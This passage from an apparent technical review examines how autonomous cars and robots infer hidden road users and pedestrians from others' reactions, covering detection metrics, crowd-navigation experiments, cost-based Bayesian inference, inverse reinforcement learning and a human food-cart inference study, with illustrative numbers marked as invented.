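The two λs weight position and classification. Hungarian matching, a standard algorithm, finds the set of pairings with the lowest total cost. All unpaired points count as empty.

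For example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1 to the point exactly where a car is and 0.9 to a point 1.5 meters away (these numbers are invented). With both weights at 1 and distance in meters, the matching cost is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 for the exact point and 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 for its neighbor, so the car is paired with the exact point. If λ_class is 3, the costs are −0.3 and −1.2, and the car is paired with the neighbor. The neighbor then counts as a correct detection with a small penalty for the error in position, and marking every nearby point no longer improves the model's result.

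The duplicates had been easy to overlook because Scene Informer was scored on *sensitivity*, the share of occupied points the model finds, and *specificity*, the share of empty points it marks as empty. Both can be high even when most of the points a model marks as occupied are empty. Suppose 5 of 1,000 points are occupied, and a model marks all 5 as occupied along with 80 empty ones. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity 0.92, but its *precision*, the share of marked points that are occupied, is only 0.06. The Matthews correlation coefficient, defined earlier, is 0.23.

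With its thresholds set for high sensitivity and specificity, Scene Informer had an average precision of 0.0184, or about one correct point in every 54 marked. Many of the false alarms were probably duplicates close to a real car rather than cars predicted on empty road, but for a planner each is still another possible car to avoid.

*Don't double it* compares the two models using the Matthews coefficient on recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic data. The occlusion level is the probability that a nearby road user blocks the ego vehicle's view in the test.

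| Occlusion level | Scene Informer, exact position | MatchInformer, exact position | Scene Informer, within 2 m | MatchInformer, within 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

These scores are for the version of MatchInformer that also predicts paths. The version without path prediction, whose scores appeared earlier, is slightly better at finding hidden road users, but a planner also needs predictions of where they are going. MatchInformer still makes basic mistakes in these predictions. In one scene, it assigns the same direction to all the hidden cars, including those in the oncoming lane.

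The Matthews coefficient is a fairer measure than sensitivity and specificity when so few points are occupied, but it does not account for safety. The invented model that found all 5 road users with 80 false alarms scores 0.23. A model that found only 3 of them, with 3 false alarms, would score 0.55 despite missing two people. As with the accuracy figures for the intersection, a single score does not determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more hidden road user.

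### Reactions or memory

Scene Informer and MatchInformer both take the previous second of traffic as input, so a high score on hidden cars may come more from memory of cars that were visible a moment earlier than from inference based on other drivers' reactions.

*Don't double it* illustrates this with two scenes, each containing one hidden car that the ego vehicle saw earlier and one that it never saw. Both models find the previously seen car in each scene. They miss the never-seen car in one scene and give it some probability in the other. Two scenes are too few to tell how often reactions help, and the Matthews scores combine the two kinds of car. Scoring never-seen cars separately would help, but a stronger test would replace the visible drivers' movements with ones that contain no reaction and measure how far the score drops. *Don't double it* includes neither test. Its ablation, a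 comparison with part of the model switched off, removes path prediction instead.

Remembering road users after they disappear from view can help a good deal on its own. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *BeyondSight* that about 30 percent of the road users in nuScenes are completely unobservable at any given moment. Keeping track of road users after they disappear raised their system's detection score for unobservable road users from 0 to 0.249 (on a scale of 0 to 1), and the average error of its planned path fell from 0.61 to 0.54 meters. The benchmark leaves out road users who had not been visible before and sudden maneuvers behind an obstruction, which are the cases where another driver's reaction would be most useful.

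Remembering what was recently visible can also rule out hidden road users. If the road beside a truck was in full view and empty a second ago, a fast car cannot be just behind the truck now, because it would have had to cross the visible stretch. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, applied this test to possible hidden road users in eight Waymo scenes. Extending the memory from 1 frame to 20 eliminated about 18 percent of the possible vehicles and 22 percent of the possible pedestrians. Other drivers' behavior could help narrow down the roughly four-fifths that remained.

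Data recorded from a car make it hard to measure how well a model finds road users the car never saw. These road users have no labels in the data, so a correct prediction counts as a false alarm. Researchers work around this by recreating blocked views among labeled road users, but this leaves out the best-hidden ones. Christianos and colleagues suspect that such gaps affected their results. When they simulated whole drives, their planner had a slightly lower cost than one that supposedly had information about every hidden road user.

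The gaps also make tests easier. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses roadside sensors that capture an entire intersection. When its developers removed the road users that a car's own sensors would have missed, three of the four driving systems they discuss scored higher. VAD's score, for example, rose from 62.29 to 65.89.

A planner can also be cautious near blind spots without interpreting anyone's behavior. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* describes a planner that estimates risk from the road layout and the limits of the ego vehicle's view. In 100 Waymo scenes, its smallest time to collision averaged 7.72 seconds, against 4.32 seconds for a planner using Scene Informer's predictions and 3.59 seconds for one that ignored hidden areas. Much of the gain came from training on artificial scenes with dangerous hidden vehicles, since the average was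 only 4.91 seconds after training on recorded traffic alone.

Reactions may still be useful despite this result. In all 100 scenes, a hidden road user interacted with the ego vehicle, so slowing down was always a good idea. None of the measures counts lost time, so a planner that drove very slowly past every blind corner would do well on them. Like the street-video test, the comparison also gives no credit for recognizing that a corner is empty, which other drivers' behavior could help with.

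### What developers say they do

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has held a patent on a broad version of the idea since 2017. Lombrozo, Teller and Templeton (2017), in *Inferring state of traffic signal and other aspects of a vehicle's environment*, describe a vehicle that uses what its sensors observe to infer something they do not, and drives accordingly. The patent allows Waymo to stop others from using this method, but it is not evidence that Waymo's own cars use it.

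Waymo's later documents describe other ways of dealing with hidden road users. In a patent document, Waymo (2023) proposes using observations from many of its vehicles to estimate which road users might be hidden at a particular location. This improves the prior P(s) in Bayes' rule but doesn't change the likelihood of other drivers' actions. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation* (2022) proposes locating points on the human body to improve direct detection of people who step out from behind vehicles. The same technique helps the car read a traffic controller's hand signals, which, unlike a driver's braking, are meant to convey information.

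None of these documents states that Waymo's cars infer a hidden pedestrian from another driver's braking, but the cars may still do something similar. A network that learns to drive from recorded traffic could learn to slow when the car in the next lane slows, even if nobody designed it to, and outsiders would have difficulty confirming this.

In *Research Publications*, the self-driving developer Five AI describes one of its algorithms, which estimates other drivers' goals and hidden obstacles together because a hidden obstacle can make a driver seem to be heading somewhere else. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) includes a scripted example in which the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left onto a main road and a building blocks its view to the right. A car from the left stops at the junction and stays there, with no sign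 that it is about to turn. The ego vehicle infers that a hidden vehicle is blocking the other car's way, so it turns into the gap sooner than it otherwise would.

In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider social reasoning in traffic a largely unsolved problem. One of their examples is slowing down when a ball rolls into the road because a child may be following it. They are discussing systems that still rely on a human driver, so their conclusion may not apply to driverless taxis.

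A recent collision shows when other drivers' reactions would reveal little about a hidden pedestrian. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that one of the company's cars hit a young pedestrian who came out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica on January 23. According to the company, the car detected the pedestrian as soon as they began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. The SUV was already stopped. If it had stopped for a reason unrelated to the pedestrian, or had nobody in it, it would have looked the same whether or not a child was about to step out.

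## A robot moving through a crowd it can only partly see

Lanes limit where a hidden car can be, but pedestrians in a station hall can walk in any direction, and they block a small robot's view of one another. Someone who slows or steps aside in open space, however, may be making room for a person the robot cannot see. Mun, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors*, trained a robot to use such clues. They trained the inference and the planning together, so the robot's success at reaching its goal affects what it learns to infer, whereas most of the traffic methods estimate what is hidden and then pass the result to a separate planner.

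In the simulation, six walkers start around a circle with a radius of four meters, and each heads for the opposite side. The robot starts at least six meters from the center and has to reach the center, where the walkers' paths cross. It can see three meters in every direction, except where a walker blocks its view.

The robot's map is a 10-by-10-meter occupancy grid. The three-meter circle covers only 28 percent of that area, so most of the map is unknown even when nobody blocks the view. The robot receives four of these maps, covering the last second. If a walker was visible earlier in that second, the robot can extrapolate their path. If they were out of view the whole time, it has to rely mainly on how the others move.

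### Two encoders and a planner

The method uses two encoders, networks that each compress a map into a short list of numbers called a code. As with the autoencoder for drivers, a decoder can turn a code back into a map.

Mun and colleagues train the first encoder and the decoder on the full map, which shows all the walkers, and then freeze both. The second encoder receives only the four partial maps. For each moment in the simulation, training compares the two codes and penalizes the second encoder for the squared distance between them:

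loss = ‖z_full − z_partial‖²

The second encoder can reduce this loss only by using something in the partial maps that predicts the rest of the full map, such as a visible walker's detour. As an invented example, suppose the first number in the code is 4 when there is a hidden walker and 0 otherwise. If a detour makes a hidden walker 80 percent likely, the second encoder minimizes its average loss by giving 3.2. The code therefore blends the possibilities, whereas Itkina and colleagues' method for drivers keeps several possible maps separate.

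The planner receives this code along with the robot's velocity and its position relative to the goal. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 5 for a collision. It also gains a little for moving toward the goal, loses a little for moving away, and is penalized for coming within 25 centimeters of someone. For example, it loses half a point for passing at 5 centimeters.

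These rewards shape the second encoder as well as the planner, so the code tends to retain information that helps the robot reach its goal. In one example, the map decoded from the code emphasized two hidden walkers who might get in the robot's way more than a third who was moving away. After training, the robot needs only the second encoder and the planner.

### Fewer collisions, and two possible reasons

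Mun and colleagues tested each version of the robot in 500 episodes. The table shows the share of those in which each version reached the goal without a collision. The "inference component" is the training that pulls the second code toward the first, plus a standard penalty that keeps the codes regular.

| Version | Three-meter view | Full view |
|---|---|---|
| Current map only | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Last second of maps | 0.82 | 0.87 |
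| Last second of maps and inference component | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the three-meter view and the same second of history, the inference component cuts the number of collisions from 90 to 45. The robot also takes a shorter path and reaches the goal in 13.9 seconds on average, compared with 16.4 without the component, so it isn't avoiding collisions by waiting for the crowd to clear.

The difference of nine percentage points is too large to be explained by the choice of 500 episodes, since the standard error is about two points. It is less clear how much the results would change if the researchers retrained the networks from a different random start. *PRISM* (2026), a later simulation study of crowd navigation, lists its lack of independent training runs as a limitation.

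The component also helps a robot with the full view, which has no hidden walkers to infer. As the right-hand column shows, that robot's success rises from 0.87 to 0.97, an improvement at least as large as the one for the robot with the three-meter view. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than inferring hidden people. One likely source is the first encoder, which gives the planner a compact description of the scene that it would otherwise have to learn from rewards alone.

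If the component mainly made up for missing information, it should narrow the gap between the robot with the three-meter view and the one with the full view. Instead, the gap grows from 4 points in the first row to 5 in the second and 6 in the third. This doesn't rule out inference, because a better-trained planner may also make better use of a full view. But the difference between 0.82 and 0.91 could come from inferring hidden people, better training, or both.

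### Does the robot know where the hidden people are?

Mun and colleagues also decoded the robot's codes into maps and compared these with the true maps. They used the image-similarity score from the crosswalk experiment, with an extra term for unknown cells. Lower scores are better.

| Part of the score | Inferred map | Raw partial view |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied cells | 43.5 | 27.7 |
| Free cells | 0.04 | 14.8 |
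| Unknown cells | 398 | 400 |
| Total | 441 | 443 |

The totals are practically equal, given their standard errors of 2.8 and 6.8. About nine-tenths of each total comes from the unknown cells. The true map has no unknown cells to compare them with, so their contribution is probably close to a fixed penalty. Without it, the totals are 43.5 for the inferred map and 42.5 for the raw view.

The inferred map is much better on free cells, but doing well there takes little inference. Six walkers cover only about 2 percent of the map, so relabeling every unknown cell in the raw view as free would also give a score close to zero on free cells. The score on occupied cells would stay at the raw view's 27.7, so the relabeled map would beat the inferred map overall.

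The inferred map is clearly worse on occupied cells, partly because the score also covers visible walkers. The raw view shows them where the sensor found them, and the decoder redraws them less exactly. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the robot locates hidden walkers. Measuring that would require scoring the hidden cells separately, as Itkina and colleagues did at the intersection.

Mun and colleagues tried training the second encoder to reproduce the true map more accurately, but left this out of the final version because it made navigation worse. The conflict resembles the one in *Don't double it* between predicting paths and finding hidden road users.

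In the crowd, the evidence that the robot steers better is stronger than the evidence that it locates hidden people accurately. Steering may not require precise positions, since the robot may only need to know that passing on the left is risky, whether the person there is two meters away or three. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* argues similarly that, for cars, the paths of hidden road users are too uncertain to predict well and a map of risk is more useful to a planner.

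In some individual scenes, the robot also seems to read people's reactions correctly. In one, a visible walker moves slowly, and the decoded map shows people ahead of that walker. In another, a walker turns to avoid someone, and the map shows somebody on the side the walker turned away from. These scenes illustrate what the method can do, but we can't tell from them how often it succeeds.

### Walkers who turn only for one another

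The simulated walkers follow Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA). Each walker heads for its goal at its preferred velocity. If that would soon lead to a collision with a neighbor, the walker switches to the closest velocity that avoids the collision, assuming the neighbor will also do its share to avoid it.

In this simulation, walkers have little reason to turn or slow down except to avoid each other. If no visible walker explains a detour, a hidden one almost certainly does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hidden walker is nearby one time in five and causes a detour half the time, and that the same detour happens one time in a hundred when no hidden walker is nearby. Seeing the detour then raises the probability of a hidden walker from 0.2 to 0.93. In a real station, people also turn to read a sign or head for a shop. If they do this one time in five, the same detour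 raises the probability only to 0.38.

ORCA also assumes that everyone can see everyone else. A simulated walker can therefore react to a neighbor hidden behind a third person, which would make it a better sensor than a real pedestrian whose view is blocked.

The walkers never react to the robot. Mun and colleagues chose this because a robot among people who always step aside could go straight to its goal without learning to avoid them. The choice makes navigation harder than it would be among real people, so the robot's collisions in 9 percent of episodes don't predict how often it would collide with people in a shopping center. It also makes the inference easier, because the robot is never the cause of a person's detour. Afolabi and colleagues made the same assumption about drivers. Outside the simulation, a robot trained this way might take a person stepping out of its way as a sign that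 somebody is hidden beside them.

ORCA steers the robot poorly. Even with a full view, the robot succeeded in only 70 percent of episodes, probably because ORCA assumes that the walkers will also move to avoid the robot. With the three-meter view, it succeeded in 44 percent. This 26-point drop is much larger than that of any learned planner, so a simple comparison with ORCA would exaggerate how much a robot's performance suffers when it cannot see everyone.

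More recent studies still rely on the rule. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) includes occlusions and mixes walkers who adapt to the robot with others who ignore it, but all the walkers follow ORCA. *PRISM* varies one of the rule's parameters to create walkers with different styles, and infers each walker's style from their movement. It acknowledges that real behavior depends on context and varies in more than one way.

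### From the simulator to real people

Mun and colleagues also ran their method on a Turtlebot 2i, a small wheeled robot that detects people with a laser scanner. They retrained the network with four simulated pedestrians and the robot's speed limits. Members of their lab acted as the crowd. When three visible people suddenly turned right, the robot inferred that someone was hidden on the left and avoided a collision.

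The demonstration shows that the network can run on real sensor readings and respond sensibly to at least one staged encounter. The researchers report neither a success rate for the robot nor a comparison with one that lacks the inference component, so the trial cannot show that inferring the hidden person prevented a collision. They leave testing on real pedestrian data, with more people, to future work.

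No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured, on recordings of real crowds, how well a robot infers hidden people from the reactions of visible ones. In *Dynamic crowd occlusion inference algorithm using single-wire LiDAR*, Bao, Xiang and colleagues (2025) use a similar method, with a network that also infers hidden space from pedestrians' reactions. Its success rate stayed above 91 percent as the number of people changed, without retraining. They also tried it on a wheeled robot, but their summary gives no figures for that trial. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026), which models how readily pedestrians respond to a robot, likewise combines simulations with one robot trial and leaves measured field trials for later. *Don't double it* uses Waymo recordings that include real pedestrians, but in road traffic, and its detection scores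 combine them with cars and bicycles.

One obstacle, as with recordings from cars, is the lack of labels for people the robot never saw. Amirian, Hayet and Pettré (2021) knew of no public robot recordings with such labels, so in *What we see and What we don't see* they used recordings that tracked everyone in a crowd. They replaced one pedestrian with a simulated robot on the same path and worked out which people its scanner would have missed.

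Their method learns how people typically stand relative to one another and uses this to estimate where hidden people are. For example, companions on a shopping street mostly walk side by side, and people passing through a bottleneck form lines. If the robot sees part of a line, the method extends the line into the hidden area. This makes the prior probability of a hidden person at each position more accurate, without interpreting anyone's detour as a reaction to something the robot can't see.

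In dense crowds from controlled experiments, the completed maps had smaller errors than maps that left out the hidden people. The method gave no improvement at the entrance of a university building, where few people were hidden, and Amirian and colleagues conclude that making no prediction is better there.

The same kind of recording could test Mun and colleagues' method and supply the full maps that its first encoder needs. In *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow this approach with other moving systems, training on complete recordings and then hiding some of the parts. In one test they hid a whole limb of a moving person and reconstructed its path from the rest of the body. A limb's movements are probably much easier to reconstruct than those of a stranger behind two other pedestrians, because the limb is attached to the body. Replayed crowds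 are also limited because the people in them cannot react to the robot.

A robot can also benefit from what people see without inferring what they have seen. In *Following Is All You Need* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the robot picks someone ahead who is walking toward its goal at a suitable speed, and follows them. If that person steers around somebody the robot cannot see, the robot goes around too. The researchers tested it among replayed pedestrians, cyclists and cars from a university campus. In the most crowded stretch of a roundabout scene, the robot averaged 0.54 video frames in collision per run, compared with 13.42 for the same planner without a leader. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding hidden people, since a leader also helps the robot past people it can see. When nobody suitable is going its way, the robot has to plan its own route.

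## Inferring the hidden pedestrian from a driver's costs

Most of the methods described so far learn from examples how people move when something is nearby. Sun and colleagues instead calculate how a driver would move, using a model of what drivers want. A driver who wants to make good time, ride smoothly and avoid hitting anyone has reason to brake if a pedestrian is ahead and little reason otherwise. The calculation works even at a crosswalk where nobody has recorded a car braking.

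The hidden state can also be a traffic signal rather than an object on a map. In one of their examples, the ego vehicle wants to turn right at a red light but should yield to two approaching cars. Cars in a left-turn lane begin to accelerate, which suggests that they have a green arrow the ego vehicle cannot see and that the ego vehicle can turn safely.

### From costs to a belief

Sun and colleagues use the noisily rational model introduced earlier:

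P(a | s) ∝ e^(−Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the lowest total cost the driver could achieve over the next few seconds after taking action a, if s were the true state. Each extra unit of cost makes an action about 2.7 times less likely. The braking probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 in the crosswalk example come from this formula.

The calculation of Q includes the ego vehicle's planned movements. If the other driver may be slowing to let the ego vehicle change lanes, braking has a low cost even when the crosswalk is empty, so it is weaker evidence of a pedestrian. Afolabi and colleagues' method cannot make this correction. But Sun and colleagues do not model how human drivers react to one another, so a driver who stops only because the car in front has stopped can still mislead the ego vehicle.

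The ego vehicle updates its belief every tenth of a second, using the previous result as the new prior, which can make it overconfident. If each update multiplied the odds by eight, as in the crosswalk example, three updates would raise the probability of a pedestrian to 0.98. But a driver who has begun braking for a bus stop will also still be braking three tenths of a second later. A cost for sudden changes in acceleration would partly correct for this, because it makes continued braking likely whatever the reason.

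### Planning for both possibilities

The ego vehicle chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of the plan's costs in each possible state, weighted by the probability of that state. As an invented example, suppose driving on has a cost of 100 if a pedestrian is there and 0 otherwise, while slowing has a cost of 5 either way. Driving on is the better plan only if the probability of a pedestrian is below 0.05. The ego vehicle therefore slows at the prior of 0.1. If the other driver holds speed, the probability falls to 0.024 and the ego vehicle drives on, so the inference can save time as well as prevent collisions.

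The planner also has to keep a safe distance from road users in every state it considers, however improbable. To keep this from making the car too cautious to move, Sun and colleagues drop any state whose probability is below a small threshold. A small change in the threshold can change the plan. If the probability that a pedestrian is present is 0.024, the pedestrian restricts the plan if the threshold is 0.02 but not if it is 0.03.

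Sun and colleagues simulated one scene, in which the ego vehicle and a human-driven car approached a crosswalk side by side. With a pedestrian crossing, they compared their planner with an aggressive one that ignored the hidden area. The aggressive planner braked hard once the pedestrian came into view, but too late to yield. Their planner started preparing to stop earlier, when the other driver slowed. With nobody crossing, they compared their planner with a conservative one that assumed somebody was. The conservative planner slowed even though the other driver did not, while theirs kept a fairly high speed.

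These are single runs, with no collision rates or average delays, so they show only that the method can work. In both runs, the other driver also reliably slowed for the pedestrian and otherwise drove on. A driver who didn't slow for a pedestrian would be more dangerous, because the ego vehicle would become more confident that the way was clear than if it had ignored the driver. A planner with the same prior but no inference would also have been a useful comparison, since the aggressive and conservative planners are both extremes.

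### Learning the costs first

The method first needs the cost of each action. Sun and colleagues treat cost as a weighted sum of features and estimate the weights with a technique from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). This technique seeks weights that make the model's expected features match those in the recordings. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), by the same researchers, gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. The model's expected totals for the same trips should match these figures.

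Many probability distributions over routes would match these totals. In one of them, the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and circles for 136 miles on that trip. The method chooses the distribution with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the totals allow. In this distribution, a route's probability is proportional to e raised to minus its cost, as in the formula for drivers' actions. Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On average, the predicted route matched 79 percent of the distance the driver covered, compared with 72 percent for a model that predicted the fastest route.

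Applying the same principle to the crosswalk means adjusting the costs until the model brakes as often as the recorded drivers did. If they braked for 80 percent of pedestrians and at 10 percent of empty crosswalks, the fitted costs are 2.2 for braking and 3.6 for driving on toward a pedestrian, the same values as earlier.

Sun and colleagues first learn the costs, assuming that drivers perceive the true state, and then infer what is hidden. They do not describe the recordings they used. The assumption is a problem if the drivers were reacting to something missing from the data. Suppose that parked vans hid half of the pedestrians from the recording equipment but not from the drivers. The counts below are invented.

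| On the crosswalk | Approaches | Driver braked |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, in the data | 100 | 80 |
| Pedestrian, missing from the data | 100 | 80 |
| Nobody | 800 | 80 |

In the data, 900 crosswalks appear to be empty, and drivers brake at 160 of them, or 17.8 percent. To match this rate, the method lowers the cost of braking from 2.2 to 1.5, which wrongly attributes reactions to real pedestrians to a general willingness to brake. When the ego vehicle later sees a driver brake, its estimated probability of a pedestrian rises from 0.1 to only 0.33 instead of 0.47. The second stage cannot correct this because the costs are already fixed.

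No one could detect the mistake from the data alone. If the 100 missing pedestrians had been dogs, the recordings would look identical, but 17.8 percent would be the correct rate of braking without a pedestrian, and 0.33 would be the correct answer in places with as many dogs.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) describes the same ambiguity in medicine. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, standard inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. The data are equally consistent with doctors who always chose correctly, so choosing between the explanations requires judging whether to trust the doctors or the records.

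Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and, like Sun and colleagues, learn the reward function first and then freeze it. They then look for the smallest adjustment to each patient's rewards that makes the doctors' actions look near-optimal. In a simulated cancer treatment, hiding more of the patient's condition lowered the accuracy of standard inverse reinforcement learning from 93.7 to 87.9 percent and raised the average adjustment from 0.54 to 1.65. A larger adjustment is therefore some evidence that information is missing, but it doesn't identify that information. This evidence is also incomplete, because the frozen rewards may already include the doctors' average reaction to the missing information.

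Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also interpret the noise in the noisily rational model as missing information. In their account, drivers always choose the best action, and their choices look random only because they know things the observer doesn't. A driver who brakes at an empty crosswalk one time in ten therefore has a reason each time. They prove that the maximum-entropy method is a special case of this model, but the standard formula follows only if the unseen reasons are independent and have the same distribution for every action. These conditions fail when a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, because that one pedestrian gives every approaching driver a reason to brake.

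Drivers also react to hazards that might be there. In *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations* (2018), Parashar, Cosgun and colleagues had 24 people drive past parked vans and trucks in a simulator. A pedestrian walked out from behind the vehicle 30 percent of the time. The drivers steered away from the parked vehicle before they could know whether anyone was there, and all but one of them still hit a pedestrian at least once. A method that assumes drivers know the true state would have to attribute a detour around a van with nobody behind it to a preference for keeping away from vans. The experiment may exaggerate this caution, because pedestrians had stepped out from behind vans in the practice run.

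The assumption can fail in the opposite direction when drivers overlook something the data do include. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues simulate drivers who ignore ice and plan as if the road were dry. An observer who assumes perfect perception could conclude that such a driver doesn't mind skidding. They show that standard inverse reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to recover this kind of behavior, and instead estimate what drivers attend to. Their method takes the drivers' rewards as known, whereas *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations* (Qiu and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) estimates the costs together with the hidden road users' paths.

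### When everyone does the same thing

Sun and colleagues also want the ego vehicle to learn from groups, for example by inferring the local traffic speed and following it. To do this, they multiply together the likelihoods of all the visible drivers' actions:

P(v | a₁, …, a_M) ∝ P(v) × P(a₁ | v) × … × P(a_M | v)

Here v is the prevailing speed and M is the number of drivers. The ego vehicle is then penalized for departing from that speed, but may never exceed the legal limit. It would therefore slow down with slow traffic but not speed with fast traffic. Sun and colleagues did not simulate this part of the method.

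Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, propose following other drivers without inferring why they act as they do. They argue that a car cannot list every possible explanation in advance. If it has never been given the rule about making way for ambulances, it has no hypothesis that explains why everyone is moving to the right. Their car instead adds a penalty to its usual objective:

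penalty = distance from the group's average behavior / variance within the group

The variance determines when the car follows other drivers and what it copies from them. If three cars drive at 68, 70 and 72 kilometers per hour, the variance is 4. If they drive at 60, 70 and 80, it is 100, so the pull toward 70 is 25 times weaker. If the others agree only in speed, the car can match their speed and ignore their steering.

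In simulation, this car swerved with the others around a stalled car it could not detect, and moved over for an ambulance. It also sped up when everyone else was above the limit, and followed the three cars ahead off the highway at the wrong exit. When Landolfi and Dragan added enough noise to the other cars' paths, the car no longer detected the swerve and crashed.

They also showed people videos of these scenes. In a second study, which left out the stalled car, 83 percent would rather ride in the car that followed others, and 91 percent would rather share the road with it. Only 12 people seem to have taken part, and they judged a few prepared scenes, so the result is weak evidence about how often following would help in real traffic.

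The wrong exit shows why it can matter whether drivers act alike because of a fact about the road or because of what they want. Seeing more drivers do the same thing doesn't settle which it is. Suppose three drivers go slowly around a bend. There may be ice on it, with a prior probability of 0.01, or people in the area may like to drive slowly, with a prior of 0.2. Each driver goes slowly with probability 0.9 if either explanation is true and 0.1 if neither is (all these numbers are invented). Seeing three slow drivers raises the probability of ice to about 0.05. Seeing thirty would leave it there, because each slow driver is equally likely under both explanations.

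The observer needs a case where the explanations predict different behavior. People who like driving slowly would also have been slow before the bend. If the same three drivers were going at normal speed before it, the probability of ice rises to 0.88. It also helps if the drivers have different goals. A taxi driver in a hurry and a nervous learner are unlikely to both prefer swerving at the same spot, although the learner may have copied the taxi.

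A car can correctly make way for an ambulance by copying other cars, without inferring why they moved. The cause matters more with a pedestrian, because pedestrians move. One group that Landolfi and Dragan's car copies is every car it has seen pass through its current position, so it may swerve around someone who has already reached the sidewalk. A car that had inferred a pedestrian could predict when the pedestrian would finish crossing.

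### Costs or a learned likelihood

Learning the likelihood directly, as in Afolabi and colleagues' driver sensor model, requires recordings of both what drivers did and what was ahead of them, with enough examples of each combination. Nobody has to specify what drivers care about. The cost-based version needs a list of cost terms, a list of possible hidden states, and a model of how cars move. It must also compute each driver's best plan under every hidden state, many times a second.

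In return, the costs can be adjusted for a place where nobody has recorded any driving. Suppose braking costs the driver 3.0 on a faster road instead of 2.2, while the other costs stay the same. Drivers then brake for a pedestrian with probability 0.65 and at an empty crosswalk with probability 0.05. They brake less often in both cases, but braking is stronger evidence of a pedestrian than on the slower road, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.60. A table learned on the slower road would still give 0.47.

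*Navigate Like a Cabbie* makes a similar argument about routes. A model that learns the cost of road features, such as speed limits and number of lanes, can predict routes through streets the driver has never visited. Predicting each turn directly would take far more data, because a turn depends on the destination and on conditions along all the roads ahead. A small change in the surroundings can also alter behavior considerably. In Parashar and colleagues' study, drivers on a one-way road began to steer away from the parked vehicle 36 to 40 meters before reaching it, but with oncoming traffic they waited until they were 13 to 16 meters away. The researchers trained a separate model for each of their eight combinations of vehicle size, position and traffic. A single model with a cost for approaching oncoming cars might have explained the difference.

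Learned costs apply to new situations only to the extent that people's preferences stay the same. In a survey for *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, only 6 of 21 students preferred the same route between two familiar places at all times of day and after snow. *Fine-Grained Driving Behavior Prediction via Context-Aware Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that a precise model of driving on residential streets fails when drivers' strategies vary with the weather, the time of day, the width of the road or the direction of traffic. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to learn a separate objective function for each scenario. But each function then needs its own recordings, which removes much of the advantage over a learned table.

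Sun and colleagues did not compare their cost-based method with a directly learned likelihood, so it is unclear which would find more hidden pedestrians at an unfamiliar crosswalk. The answer probably depends on how that crosswalk differs from those in the training data. The cost-based method should adapt better to a wider or faster road. If local drivers care less about pedestrians, both methods will produce wrong inferences from their driving until they are trained on local data.

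## How people locate things they cannot see by watching someone search

The driver in the crosswalk example brakes for something already in view. A person who is searching may have to walk around a corner to see what is there, so each turn in their route can reflect something they have just discovered. Baker and colleagues tested how well people can interpret such a route. In the second of their two experiments, participants used the path of someone searching for lunch to work out where three food carts were. Like the ego vehicle in Sun and colleagues' method, participants knew what the other person wanted and had to infer the hidden state that explained the movements.

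### One path and 24 possible worlds

The three carts, A, B and C, sell Afghani, Burmese and Colombian food. They stand in the north, west and east spots, but participants don't know which cart is in which spot. They know that the searcher prefers A to B and B to C, and that he keeps looking until he finds the best cart that is open. A and B may be closed, but C is always open. The searcher can see a cart, and whether it is open, only when no wall blocks his view.

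At the start, he can see only the north cart. In one scenario, he walks on until the west cart comes into view, then goes back to eat at the north cart.

The north cart must be open, since he eats there. It cannot be A, because he would have gone to an open A immediately. It cannot be C either, because he would settle for C only after finding both A and B closed, and he has seen just one other cart. The north cart is therefore B.

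He left B to look for A. If the west cart had been C, A would have been in the east, and he would have gone on to check. If the west cart had been A and open, he would have eaten there. The participant therefore infers that A is in the west and closed, and that C, which the searcher never saw, is in the east.

There are six ways to arrange the carts, and A and B can each be open or closed, which makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible worlds. The table shows how many worlds fit each of several paths, assuming that all 24 are equally likely and the searcher never makes a mistake.

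| Path | Worlds that fit | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the north cart and eats | 4 | A north, B and C unknown |
| Sees north and west, eats at north | 1 | B north, A west, C east |
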